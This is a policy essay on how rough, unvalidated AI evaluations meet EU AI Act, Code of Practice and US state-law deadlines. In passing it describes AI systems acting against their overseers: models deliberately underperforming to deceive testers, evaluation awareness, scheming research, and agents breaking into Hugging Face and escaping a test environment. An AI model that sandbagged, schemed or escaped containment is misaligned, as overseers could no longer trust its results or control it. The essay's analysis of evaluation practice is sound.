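# Using Rough AI Evaluations to Meet Regulatory and Release Deadlines

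## The argument for using rough evaluations now

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Testers give the model questions or tasks, score the results, and compare the score with a human baseline, other models or a cut-off. Companies run evaluations before they release a model, and government institutes in several countries run their own. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science with contributions from over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that companies and governments partly rely on such tests for highly consequential release decisions. They also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's results before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be afterwards.

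Laws and product schedules set dates for decisions about advanced models, and many of these dates fall before anyone has closed that gap. Some researchers conclude that the field should build rough but usable tests now, so that decision-makers have some evidence. Others reply that weak tests make bad decisions more likely, and that the effort should go into making tests trustworthy.

### Rough and validated tests

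Suppose a company plans to release a new chatbot in six weeks. Its safety team worries that the chatbot could guide an untrained person through a delicate laboratory procedure that normally requires a skilled biologist. The team writes 100 questions about things that go wrong in the procedure and decides to count any model that answers 60 or more correctly as dangerous. The chatbot answers 52 correctly, so it passes the evaluation.

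This is a *rough evaluation*, a test that people use to make a decision before anyone has shown how well its results predict the outcome that the decision concerns. Even if the questions are excellent and the marking is flawless, nobody knows whether novices fail in the lab when their chatbot scores 52, or already succeed with one that scores 45.

To find out, researchers would run *uplift trials*, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI help. They would recruit novices, give half of them the chatbot and the other half only an internet search, and count how many in each group complete the procedure. After doing this with twenty models, they could compare the outcomes with the scores. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten of the models gave novices real help and the 100 questions flagged eight of those ten. The test's *sensitivity*, the share of dangerous models that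 it flags, is then 80%. If it passed seven of the ten harmless models, its *specificity*, the share of harmless models that it passes, is 70%. The same questions now make up a *validated evaluation*, because someone has checked the results against the real-world outcome they stand for and knows the error rates. The two dangerous models that passed are cases of *false reassurance*, and the three harmless models that the test flagged are *false alarms*.

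Twenty uplift trials would take a lot of work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes human studies as time-consuming, hard to design and impractical for every capability of concern. The institute uses automated question sets, which take fewer resources, to get a rough indication of what uplift trials and expert probing would find, but it warns against drawing strong claims from the automated results alone. Validation is also limited because nobody can stage a real attack as an experiment. Even a careful trial measures a harmless stand-in, and evaluators then have to show that the stand-in is a good one.

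The score of 52 also depends on *elicitation*, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability through better prompts, software tools or further training. If a user later connects the chatbot to a search engine and it scores 70, the team measured too low. A team that expects this can leave a *safety margin*, a deliberate gap between the measured result and the level it judges unacceptable. With the danger level at 60 and a margin of ten points, the team would flag any score of 50 or more, so the 52 would no longer pass. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is harder to allow for because it may change how the model behaves. Bengio and colleagues report that this recognition became more common over the year before their review.

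The team may also fail to finish its questions in six weeks. The *default decision* is what the company does with the model if nobody produces any evidence, either releasing it or holding it back. A *model with systemic risk* is the EU AI Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models, which carry extra duties. The *Code of Practice* of July 2025 is a voluntary EU document that sets out one way to meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models.

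Whether a test is rough depends partly on the claim it is used to support. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, apply this to GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions that experts with doctorates get wrong about a third of the time. They judge that a high score is reasonable evidence that a model can answer specialised multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but very poor evidence of general graduate-level reasoning, which some developers have used it to claim. A regulator could therefore take a test with a good record for one claim and get only rough evidence by using it for another.

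### Four premises and a conclusion

The case for building rough tests now runs through four premises, and each is open to a separate challenge.

| Step | What proponents hold | Where to find the test of it |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Companies and officials will take decisions on fixed dates, whatever the state of the science. | "Finding out what EU law asks for, and when"; "Finding out what US state laws ask for, and when" |
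| Time | Validated tests will not exist by those dates. | "Comparing the time available with the time validation takes" |
| Value | Rough evidence improves the decisions. | "Working out whether a rough test beats no test"; "Matching the claim to what a rough test can show"; "Spotting a rough result that misleads" |
| Harm | When rough evidence misleads, the harm is tolerable and falls on someone who can bear it. | "Settling in advance what a rough result will trigger"; "Establishing who pays when a rough result is wrong" |
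| Conclusion | Effort should therefore go to rough tests now. | "What the case for rough evaluations does and does not establish" |

Together, the premises about dates and time show that people will decide without good evidence, but not that a rough test would help. A reader could accept both premises and still prefer another response, such as a cautious default decision with no test. The argument therefore also needs the premise about value, and most of the dispute is about that premise.

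The premise about harm has two parts, and one can be true without the other. A mistake might be small enough for society to tolerate and still harm people who had no say in it. Bengio and colleagues point out that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, so the company that relied on a misleading test may suffer little of the harm itself. Some critics reject the premise altogether and regard evaluation regimes as harmful.

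The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that rough evaluations are a good use of skilled testers, who are scarce. The 100 questions might improve the decision due in six weeks and still be a poor use of the team's time if the same people could have spent those weeks validating a test that would serve the next ten decisions. Proponents need to show either that rough work leads to validated work or that near-term decisions matter more than later ones.

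### The evidence dilemma

The argument responds to what the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) and its 2026 edition call the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers have to choose before strong evidence exists. If they act early, they may entrench rules that turn out to be ineffective or even harmful. If they wait, society may be unprepared for a serious risk, and after a sudden leap in capabilities it may be too late to reduce it. Bengio and colleagues trace the dilemma mainly to gaps in scientific understanding and to developers holding information that outsiders lack. Competition between companies makes it worse. They recommend no particular policy.

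The 2025 edition did mention a partial remedy: the early-warning systems that companies and governments were building. Some of these systems trigger specific safeguards when new evidence of risk appears, while others require a developer to produce evidence of safety before release. If a test is missing under the first kind, the model is released without those safeguards. Under the second, the model cannot be released, so the developer has every reason to get some test done, even a poor one.

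Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, worry more about waiting. They argue that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, and note that calls for evidence-based policy helped delay regulation of tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985. They think AI regulation should first aim to help people identify and study the risks. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, reach a similar view from a more neutral starting point. They call current evaluation techniques "nascent and ad hoc" and recommend measures that generate evidence, including public disclosure, access for outside researchers and reporting of harmful incidents.

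Rough evaluations can be one of these measures, provided someone outside the company sees the methods and results. But the dilemma alone does not favour them. A false alarm leads to needless restrictions, which is also the risk of acting early. False reassurance leaves society as exposed as waiting would, while officials believe that somebody has checked. Salaudeen and colleagues give the same warning about benchmarks that do not measure what matters for safety.

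### Using imperfect tests, or improving them first

David Manheim's *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* makes the most direct case for using imperfect tests. Manheim grants nearly every complaint about them, including that later models have often seen the questions during training, that results shift with the wording of a prompt, and that a score of 90% has no clear meaning without context. He thinks it is a mistake either to trust evaluations or to ignore them. He compares using them with making policy on no evidence at all, which he considers very common, and argues that even bad evaluations provide some information.

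Manheim attaches three conditions to this conclusion. The people who receive a result need to know what the testers did and to which version of the model, they need context such as whether the test measures what it is supposed to measure, and they need some rule for acting on the result, because information that changes nobody's behaviour has no value in the formal sense. He says the first two are "currently a mess", while safety frameworks and regulation are slowly improving the third. If the company in the example would release its chatbot at any score, the 100 questions add nothing to its decision. The essay therefore supports rough tests for informed readers who might act differently depending on the result, which is a narrower claim than its title suggests.

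The AI Security Institute reached a similar position through practice. Its staff thought the science was too young for independent tests to certify a system as safe, but they tested anyway because they believed outside testing checks companies' claims, helps developers improve their safeguards and keeps governments informed. To meet tight schedules before a release, they were piloting three tiers of tests. The first is a set of light, automated tests that take a few days. If these turn up something worrying, a standard round with manual work follows over one to two weeks. Serious findings there lead to expert probing, and perhaps uplift studies, over several weeks. This reserves the longer tests for systems that show some sign of trouble. The weak point, which the staff list as an open question, is that if the light tests miss a dangerous model, the more thorough tests are never triggered.

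Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (covertly pursuing goals their developers do not intend), gave priority to rigour. In January 2024 it called for a "science of evals", noting that trivial formatting changes, such as labelling answers (1) instead of (A), could move a score by about five percentage points. It compared the field with aviation, which moved from early experiments through informal norms to formal standards backed by statistics, and thought evaluation was still far from ready to serve as a basis for law.

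Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (November 2024) describes the gap between the tests that rigorous safety claims require and the tests that exist. People across the field told Apollo that existing tests only spot-check a risk. Building a single good suite could take a small team several months, and errors still got through. SWE-bench, a widely used set of 2,294 software problems, contained a significant number that were unsolvable or lacked necessary detail, and cleaning it up meant hiring many engineers to check problems by hand. Apollo's staff also had no principled way to measure how hard they had tried to elicit a capability, so they could infer little from a negative result about what users might later find.

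Proponents of rough tests could quote a concession in the same post. Apollo Research expected decisions to go ahead with whatever tests were available rather than wait for better ones, but it concluded from this that funding for better tests was urgent. It estimated that running tests was perhaps a tenth of the total effort and wanted money for building them, which governments and companies tended to overlook.

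Other critics complain of alarmism. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Séb Krier of Google DeepMind wrote that most scheming papers skip basic rigour and cherry-pick results to make models look dangerous. In the same article, José Orallo, a machine learning evaluation researcher at Cambridge, agrees that the science of evaluation is "non-existent", mostly because some researchers ignore lessons from the past. Krier objects to false alarms, whereas Apollo worried mainly about dangers that tests miss. Both ask for rigour, but a change that addresses one concern, such as a lower cut-off, could easily worsen the other.

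Apollo Research's posts of 2024 no longer reflect its position. Its *We Need a Science of Scheming* (2026), from January, treats evaluations as a way to find bad behaviour in existing models and calls for research into the causes, especially which of them will worsen as training scales up. By the time of Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), evaluations had become the second priority of its scheming research because they cannot show what the next generation of models will do, although test campaigns on the leading models remained central. In late September 2026 Apollo Research went further, arguing that tests of the finished model could not have caught incidents such as the one at Hugging Face, the AI hosting company that OpenAI's agents broke into in July, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It now wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with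 the same access as employees, and its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, has told the US Senate that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are getting worse. This is a problem for both sides of the 2024 dispute, because even a good test may come too late if it begins when the model is ready for release.

Governments continue to test AI models with the methods they have. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 opinion piece on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that 11 jurisdictions have followed Britain and the United States in setting up institutes or similar bodies to test models, and that the UK institute continues its evaluations.

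Most people in this dispute want both kinds of work. Manheim helped lead an effort to find consensus on better practice, and he thinks evaluators already agree in principle on most of what needs to change. The UK institute's staff wrote that evaluators must carefully validate their stand-ins for dangerous capabilities. Apollo Research has checked its own rough tests, and reported in a research note that its tests for the precursors of scheming had limited power to predict the results of its later scheming tests. This shows that a rough test can lead to better knowledge, but also that the early version may have been worth little to anyone who relied on it in the meantime. The disagreement is over which kind of work should come first when there are too few people for both. An institute with one capable team and a decision six weeks away has to choose, and how often that happens depends largely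 on the deadlines legislators have set.

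## Finding out what EU law asks for, and when

The EU's AI Act takes effect in stages. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, companies that provide general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many different tasks, have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, including extra duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission, the EU's executive body, could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to demand information from companies, test models itself and impose fines.

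Article 111(3) of the Act gives companies more time to comply for older models. A company that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 but kept this deadline, rewriting paragraph 2 of Article 111 and adding a paragraph 4 while leaving paragraph 3 unchanged. An official who wants to know whether a company owes an evaluation therefore needs the model's release date as well as the company's name, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out.

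The same amendments did postpone the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. One premise of the case for rough tests is that decisions will fall on fixed dates whatever the state of the science. That is only partly true in the EU, because legislators can move a date when the means of complying are not ready, although they chose not to for general-purpose models.

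### How a company can show that it complies

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires companies to evaluate models with systemic risk using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The article also covers reducing risks, reporting serious incidents and cybersecurity. It does not list specific tests or set a pass mark or minimum length of testing.

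Harmonised standards could supply that detail. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one gains a *presumption of conformity*, which means regulators assume it meets the duties the standard covers unless they find evidence that it does not. No harmonised standard for evaluating general-purpose models seems to exist yet. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* mentions none and presents the Code as the way to show compliance.

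Until a standard appears, companies may rely on the Code. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is adequate for this purpose. But lawmakers noted in the July 2026 amendments that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A company could follow the whole Code and still face a finding that its tests fell short of Article 55. A company that follows neither the Code nor a harmonised standard has to show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

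The Commission lists 21 signatories, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that deals with evaluations. Meta is not on the list.

### What the Code requires of an evaluation

The safety chapter provides for two levels of testing. Under Measure 1.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, companies run lighter tests throughout a model's development at points they fix in advance, such as after a certain amount of training or before giving more people access. These tests can be automated and need not meet the chapter's quality rules. Worrying results should lead to deeper testing. Whatever the lighter tests show, the company must complete a full assessment before release, and that assessment must meet the quality rules.

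This partly fixes the weak point of the UK AI Security Institute's three-tier scheme. Under the Code, if a light test misses a danger, the thorough tests are only delayed until the release assessment. That delay matters if the harm happens inside the company before release, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

The full assessment must cover at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. In the earlier example of the company whose chatbot is due in six weeks, the 100 laboratory questions would cover part of one of these.

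For each risk, companies must run "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations, together with open-ended testing that looks for behaviour nobody expected. Appendix 3.1 requires three qualities of these evaluations:

- **Internal validity** means that the result is accurate for the test itself. Large enough samples, repeated runs and checks that the model did not see the questions in training all help to show it.
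- **External validity** means that the result is a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test.
- **Reproducibility** means that other people can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions.

Appendix 3.2 sets a minimum for elicitation. Testers should match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, and should give it the tools it is likely to have in use. If the company plans to connect its chatbot to a search engine, the score of 52, obtained without one, would not meet this requirement. Testers must also minimise the risk that the model deceives them, for instance by deliberately underperforming.

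Under Appendix 3.4, evaluators should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, shown, for example, by a doctorate, a widely used evaluation they designed or three years of relevant work. They also need enough time to design or adapt the tests, fix faults, run them and analyse the results. Samwald and colleagues give at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. A company could therefore argue for less when it reuses a familiar test, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could expect more for a new one.

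#### Outside evaluators

Under Appendix 3.5, qualified evaluators who are independent of the company must also test the model. One of two exceptions lets a company go without them if it looked early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. The company then has to consider the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but the Code does not require it to postpone the release. A company without outside evaluators should logically need stronger results from its own tests, but Samwald and colleagues give no figure for how much stronger.

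Under the other exception, a company can skip outside evaluation of a model for a given risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which is one the company already regards as safe. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question, and know of no difference between the two models that would materially increase the risk.

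This gives rough tests more weight than they first appear to have. A model can serve as the reference without having gone through the full assessment if it was on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025. Suppose a company has such a model, an older chatbot that scored 53 on the 100 questions. Its new chatbot scores 52, and the company knows of no other relevant difference. It could then release the new chatbot without outside testing for biological risk, based on comparing two scores that nobody has linked to real harm. The exception is less likely to help the makers of the most advanced models, whose new models usually score higher than their old ones. Companies must also allow a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error.

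#### The decision and the report

Before testing, a company has to define measurable levels of risk and explain how it will use them to decide what risk is acceptable. Measure 4.1 then requires a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, improvements to the model after testing, and the past accuracy of similar assessments.

Under the Code, signatories may proceed with a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. If they have not, they must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess it again. Each company makes this determination itself and does not need the AI Office's approval before release, so how strict the rule is depends on the company's own criteria and the Commission's readiness to challenge them afterwards.

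The company sends the AI Office a Model Report by the day of release. The report includes the company's reasons for finding the risks acceptable, the results of all relevant evaluations, the elicitation methods and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The samples let officials see what the model did, which a single score cannot show. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail.

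### A calendar for a release in six weeks

Suppose the company with the chatbot has signed the Code, the chatbot counts as a model with systemic risk, and release is set for Monday 22 February 2027. On Monday 11 January the company has 30 business days left, ignoring public holidays. It already has an outside evaluator under contract who can work alongside its own team.

| Date in 2027 | What the company does | Basis |
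|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Starts designing and running its evaluations | The company's own plan |
| 5 February | Finishes them, after 20 business days | Appendix 3.4 |
| 8 February | Confirms its safety framework, the document that sets out its risk levels and procedures, at the latest | Measure 1.1 (two weeks before release) |
| 8 to 19 February | Estimates the risks, decides whether they are acceptable and writes the report | The ten business days that remain |
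| 22 February | Releases the chatbot and gives the AI Office the report | Measure 7.7 |
| 15 March | Sends the full report, if it has used the whole 15-day delay | Measure 7.7 |
| 22 August | Sends an updated report, if the chatbot is still among its most capable models and no exception applies | Measure 7.6 |

The schedule works as long as nothing goes wrong. Suppose instead that the tests end on 5 February with the score of 52, which falls inside the ten-point margin from the earlier example. The company then cannot release the chatbot as it stands, so it adds a safeguard and has to assess the risk again. It can reuse any part of the first assessment that still applies, but if the new safeguard needs another 20 days of testing, that testing ends on 5 March. The delay gives the company a strong reason to get an acceptable result the first time, and the easiest ways to do that are to set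 the danger level higher or make the test less demanding.

The schedule also depends on the contract with the outside evaluator. If the company opens a public call on 11 January, the call closes on 5 February and leaves ten business days for outside testing. Allowing twenty business days would delay the release until at least 8 March. To allow twenty and still release in February, the company would have to open the call by 28 December, eight weeks before release, and even that leaves no time to choose an evaluator or agree a contract. A company that opened its call too late could not easily claim that it had searched early for an evaluator and found none.

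The company must finish the full assessment before release, so the possible delay of 15 business days applies only to the report and gives no extra time for testing. The delay is available only if the AI Office has received an interim report and considers that the company is acting in good faith. The interim report gives the company's reasons for finding the risks acceptable and describes anything that materially changes the wider risk landscape, but it does not have to include the evaluation results. People could therefore be using the chatbot for up to three weeks while the AI Office has the company's conclusion without the evidence for it.

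These dates all depend on the company choosing 22 February. For a new model, EU law sets conditions for release, and the company decides when it will try to meet them. It can get more time for a better test by postponing the launch, though the delay hurts its business. Officials have a stronger case for using rough tests because they cannot move a company's launch date. So do companies with older models, because they face a fixed date in August 2027.

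### Whether a rough test can meet the standard

Samwald and colleagues define the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Whether a company meets this part of the standard therefore depends on how its test compares with other tests. If nobody has a validated test for a risk, a company that uses the best available rough test is still at the forefront. Every company could be state of the art even if the whole field measured a danger badly.

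However, the Code also requires external validity, which it defines as suitable calibration that lets an evaluation's results be used as a proxy for the model's behaviour elsewhere. On a strict reading, a test with unknown error rates, such as the 100 questions, cannot meet this requirement.

The list of ways to show external validity supports a looser reading. A company might document the test environment, describe how it differs from the real world and show that the test covers varied conditions. The list does not include sensitivity, specificity or any comparison with real outcomes, so an honest account of the gap between the test and reality could be enough. But the items are examples, and the AI Office could ask for more.

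The looser reading seems more likely to prevail where no better test exists, because the strict one would stop companies from releasing any model whose risks they could measure only roughly. That would be hard to reconcile with the rest of the chapter, which lets companies express their risk estimates in words such as "moderate" and includes a safety margin to allow for errors in the assessment. However, the chapter also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess, and no published decision has settled the question.

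A test that is rough because the company was in a hurry is much harder to justify. The recitals, which guide how to read the Code, allow a less advanced method only if it can "conclusively" rule out the risk. The chatbot company's 100 questions could not do that. The Code's examples of evaluation methods include question sets, human uplift studies and red-teaming, in which testers attack the model. Other evaluators already use uplift studies and red-teaming, so the company would struggle to argue that a question set alone was at the forefront. Its six-week schedule is no defence, because the company set that schedule itself.

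The standard also rises over time. Under Measure 7.6, companies must update their reports if new developments undermine the external validity of their evaluations, or if evaluation methods materially improve. Suppose that in May 2027 a university group runs uplift trials and finds that chatbots scoring 45 on the 100 questions help novices complete the procedure. The company's reason for calling a score of 52 safe no longer holds, and it must revise its assessment within a reasonable time. If it cannot show that the risk is still acceptable, it may have to restrict or withdraw the chatbot.

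Apollo Research argued in 2024 that better tests needed more money. In the dispute over which work should come first, people who agree with it have a legal reason to build those tests, because a better test can change what every signatory has to do. A company has little incentive to undermine its own evaluations, so the duty depends largely on outside researchers to produce better ones. The Code gives them some help by requiring companies, after release, to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. Companies generally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days.

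### Enforcement so far

Before August 2026, the Commission depended on companies' goodwill. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI offered officials access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model in May. Anthropic had made no such offer after four or five meetings about its Mythos model, which the UK AI Security Institute had already tested directly.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can now require a company to hand over documents and other information showing how it complies with Article 55. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself under *Article 92*. It may appoint independent experts to do this and request access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, sets out the procedures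 for such tests, including how the Commission selects experts and how it conducts cases that may end in a fine.

Under Article 101, a company that ignores a request for information, answers it misleadingly or obstructs an evaluation can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to an article on Mondaq, a legal information site. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, 3% is €300 million. People harmed by a model would have to seek compensation separately, for example under EU product liability law.

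The Commission sent its first formal requests in late August 2026, though the exact day is uncertain. Mondaq gives 29 August, which was a Saturday and an unusual day for official letters, while Arab48 says only that they went out late in the month. Some requests went to developers that the Commission has not named, and concerned safety and security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab48 describes the replies from more than 30 companies as being about safety and security, but Mondaq's account is more plausible because only a small number of companies make models with systemic risk.

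Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the safety requests to journalists in Lisbon in November. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said the Commission had asked the largest companies how they used outside experts to test their models, and called such testing an obligation under the AI Act. Article 55 does not explicitly require companies to use outsiders. The Code does, with its two exceptions, so a company that has not signed it could dispute her reading.

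Arab48 reported in October that Virkkunen has also spoken of giving companies guidance on how to evaluate their models and how long evaluation takes. That guidance could matter more to a safety team than any fine, because the only figure signatories have for testing time is the Code's example of 20 business days.

There is also a dispute about when the law begins to apply. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market, not those still in testing. A Commission official told the press that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Code goes further, since signatories agree to assess risks during development too. If the official's view holds, the Commission could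 act after an escape but might be unable to penalise a company for the poor development tests that failed to predict it.

Testing can cause harm. When Virkkunen met the Commission's panel of scientific experts on 9 October, she mentioned incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models. A rushed evaluation with weak containment could therefore cause the kind of incident it was meant to warn about.

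Punto Informatico reported a request for information to Anthropic and OpenAI, although its headline called it an investigation. On Friday 6 November the Commission sent the two companies more questions, ECO reported. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. Virkkunen said companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The AI Office was still analysing the replies to its August requests. Requests for information always come first, she said, and the Commission could also open investigations.

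## Finding out what US state laws ask for, and when

Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, so US companies' duties when they release an advanced model come mostly from the states. California, New York and Illinois mainly require companies to publish their own safety procedures and follow them, whereas the EU requires them to run state-of-the-art evaluations. This weakens the premise that the law forces decisions on fixed dates, because a company can often publish a document on time without having a test.

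### Who the laws cover, and from when

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) came first and took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and then negotiated changes with lawmakers, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended version, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) followed in July 2026. In September 2026 California added two laws on auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405.

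California, New York and Illinois define who is covered in almost the same words. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, counting later fine-tuning. A *large frontier developer* has trained or started training such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers also have to publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents, but the main penalties apply only to large developers.

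The laws concern *catastrophic risk*, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

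| Law | Who it binds | What it requires | From | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Publish a safety framework and comply with it; publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Publish similar documents, with a more detailed framework; report incidents within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the state's costs | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement |
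| SB 315 (Illinois) | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | File a disclosure statement, pay a fee and report incidents within 72 hours; from 2028, publish a framework, comply with it and hire an independent auditor every year | 1 January 2027 and 1 January 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| SB 813 (California) | A state agency | Set criteria for approving expert auditors, whom no developer has to use | By 1 January 2028 | None for developers |
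| AB 1405 (California) | AI auditors | Register with the state before selling or conducting certain audits | 1 January 2029 | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general |

For a company with annual revenue of $2 billion, a $1 million penalty is 0.05% of revenue. The EU's maximum penalty of 3% of revenue would be $60 million.

### Testing, publishing and auditing

None of these laws specifies a test, sets a pass mark or requires official approval before a company releases a model. Release is therefore the default, and these laws don't let state officials block a model just because the company has no test ready.

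Under SB 53, a company's duty to test comes from its own promises. A large frontier developer must publish a *frontier AI framework* describing how it approaches ten matters, including setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assessing models against them and reviewing the results before deciding on a release. The company chooses the thresholds and methods, but must then comply with its framework.

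If the chatbot company's framework promises to put its 100 questions to every new model and the team skips them in the rush, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But if the framework promises only that qualified staff will consider biological risks, the company can skip the questions without breaking any promise. The threat of penalties therefore gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague rather than commit to a rough test with a definite cut-off.

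The company can also change its promises, and it has 30 days after a material change to its framework to publish the new version and its reasons. Suppose the chatbot scores 52, inside the ten-point margin below the danger level of 60. The company could cut the margin to five points, release the chatbot and publish the change four weeks later. SB 53 seems to allow this, and New York and Illinois set the same 30-day period. Outsiders could at least see what had changed and criticise the reasons.

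A large frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. A company that used no outside evaluators can say so and still comply. The company sets its own deadline by choosing the release date, as it does under the EU's Code of Practice.

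Illinois requires an independent audit every year, which neither California nor New York does, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as a step beyond disclosure to independent verification. The company must give its auditor access to unredacted documents and cannot make the fee depend on the findings. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

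The auditor checks whether the company complied with the Act, including its duty to follow its own framework. If the company promised to ask the 100 questions and did so, the auditor can report compliance on that point even if the questions measure the wrong thing. A determined auditor might still question the quality of the test, because the same part of the Act bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that declares its chatbot safe based on a poor test may have broken that ban.

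California's SB 813 comes closest to making state officials look at testing methods. It gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors the agency recognises as expert in assessing AI risks (chaptered text on the legislative tracking site GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Applicants must list the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. However, the agency will approve the organisations rather than their tests, and the law expressly makes hiring one optional for developers.

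From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits that AB 1405 covers, and they must meet rules on independence, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). These rules govern auditors' conduct, so a registered, independent auditor could still rely on a test that nobody has validated.

Illinois developers must start hiring auditors from 1 January 2028, which is also California's deadline for publishing its criteria. The first Illinois auditors may therefore start work before California has approved any.

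### What one company would owe on each first day

Suppose the chatbot company has annual revenue of $2 billion, has trained an earlier frontier model and operates in all three states. On 1 January 2026 it needed a published framework to comply with SB 53. It released nothing new that day, so it did not have to publish a transparency report.

On 1 January 2027, the developer needs a disclosure statement on file in New York, giving its names, offices, main owners and three contacts. It also needs a framework that describes "in detail" how it handles the same ten matters. The California framework might meet this requirement if it is specific enough. Illinois requires a separate disclosure statement from the same day.

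The chatbot's release on 22 February triggers transparency reports in California and New York, and the company can use one document for both. Illinois probably requires a report too, because its clause on transparency reports has no start date of its own. But the report has to summarise assessments made under a framework that the state does not require until 2028.

On 1 January 2028 the company needs a framework that satisfies Illinois law, and the duty to hire an auditor begins to apply to it that year. SB 813 requires nothing from it. On 1 January 2029 AB 1405 requires nothing from it directly, but if it wants an audit covered by that law, it must choose a registered auditor. The company therefore does not need a test result on any of these start dates.

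#### Saying that no adequate test exists

If the company believes that nobody has an adequate test for biological risk, its framework could say so. It could state that the company asks each model 100 questions, treats 60 correct answers as dangerous, and does not know how well the score predicts real harm. That would very probably comply, since none of the states requires a validated test. The company could instead have two outside biologists examine each model and record their judgement, because SB 53 does not require a numerical threshold.

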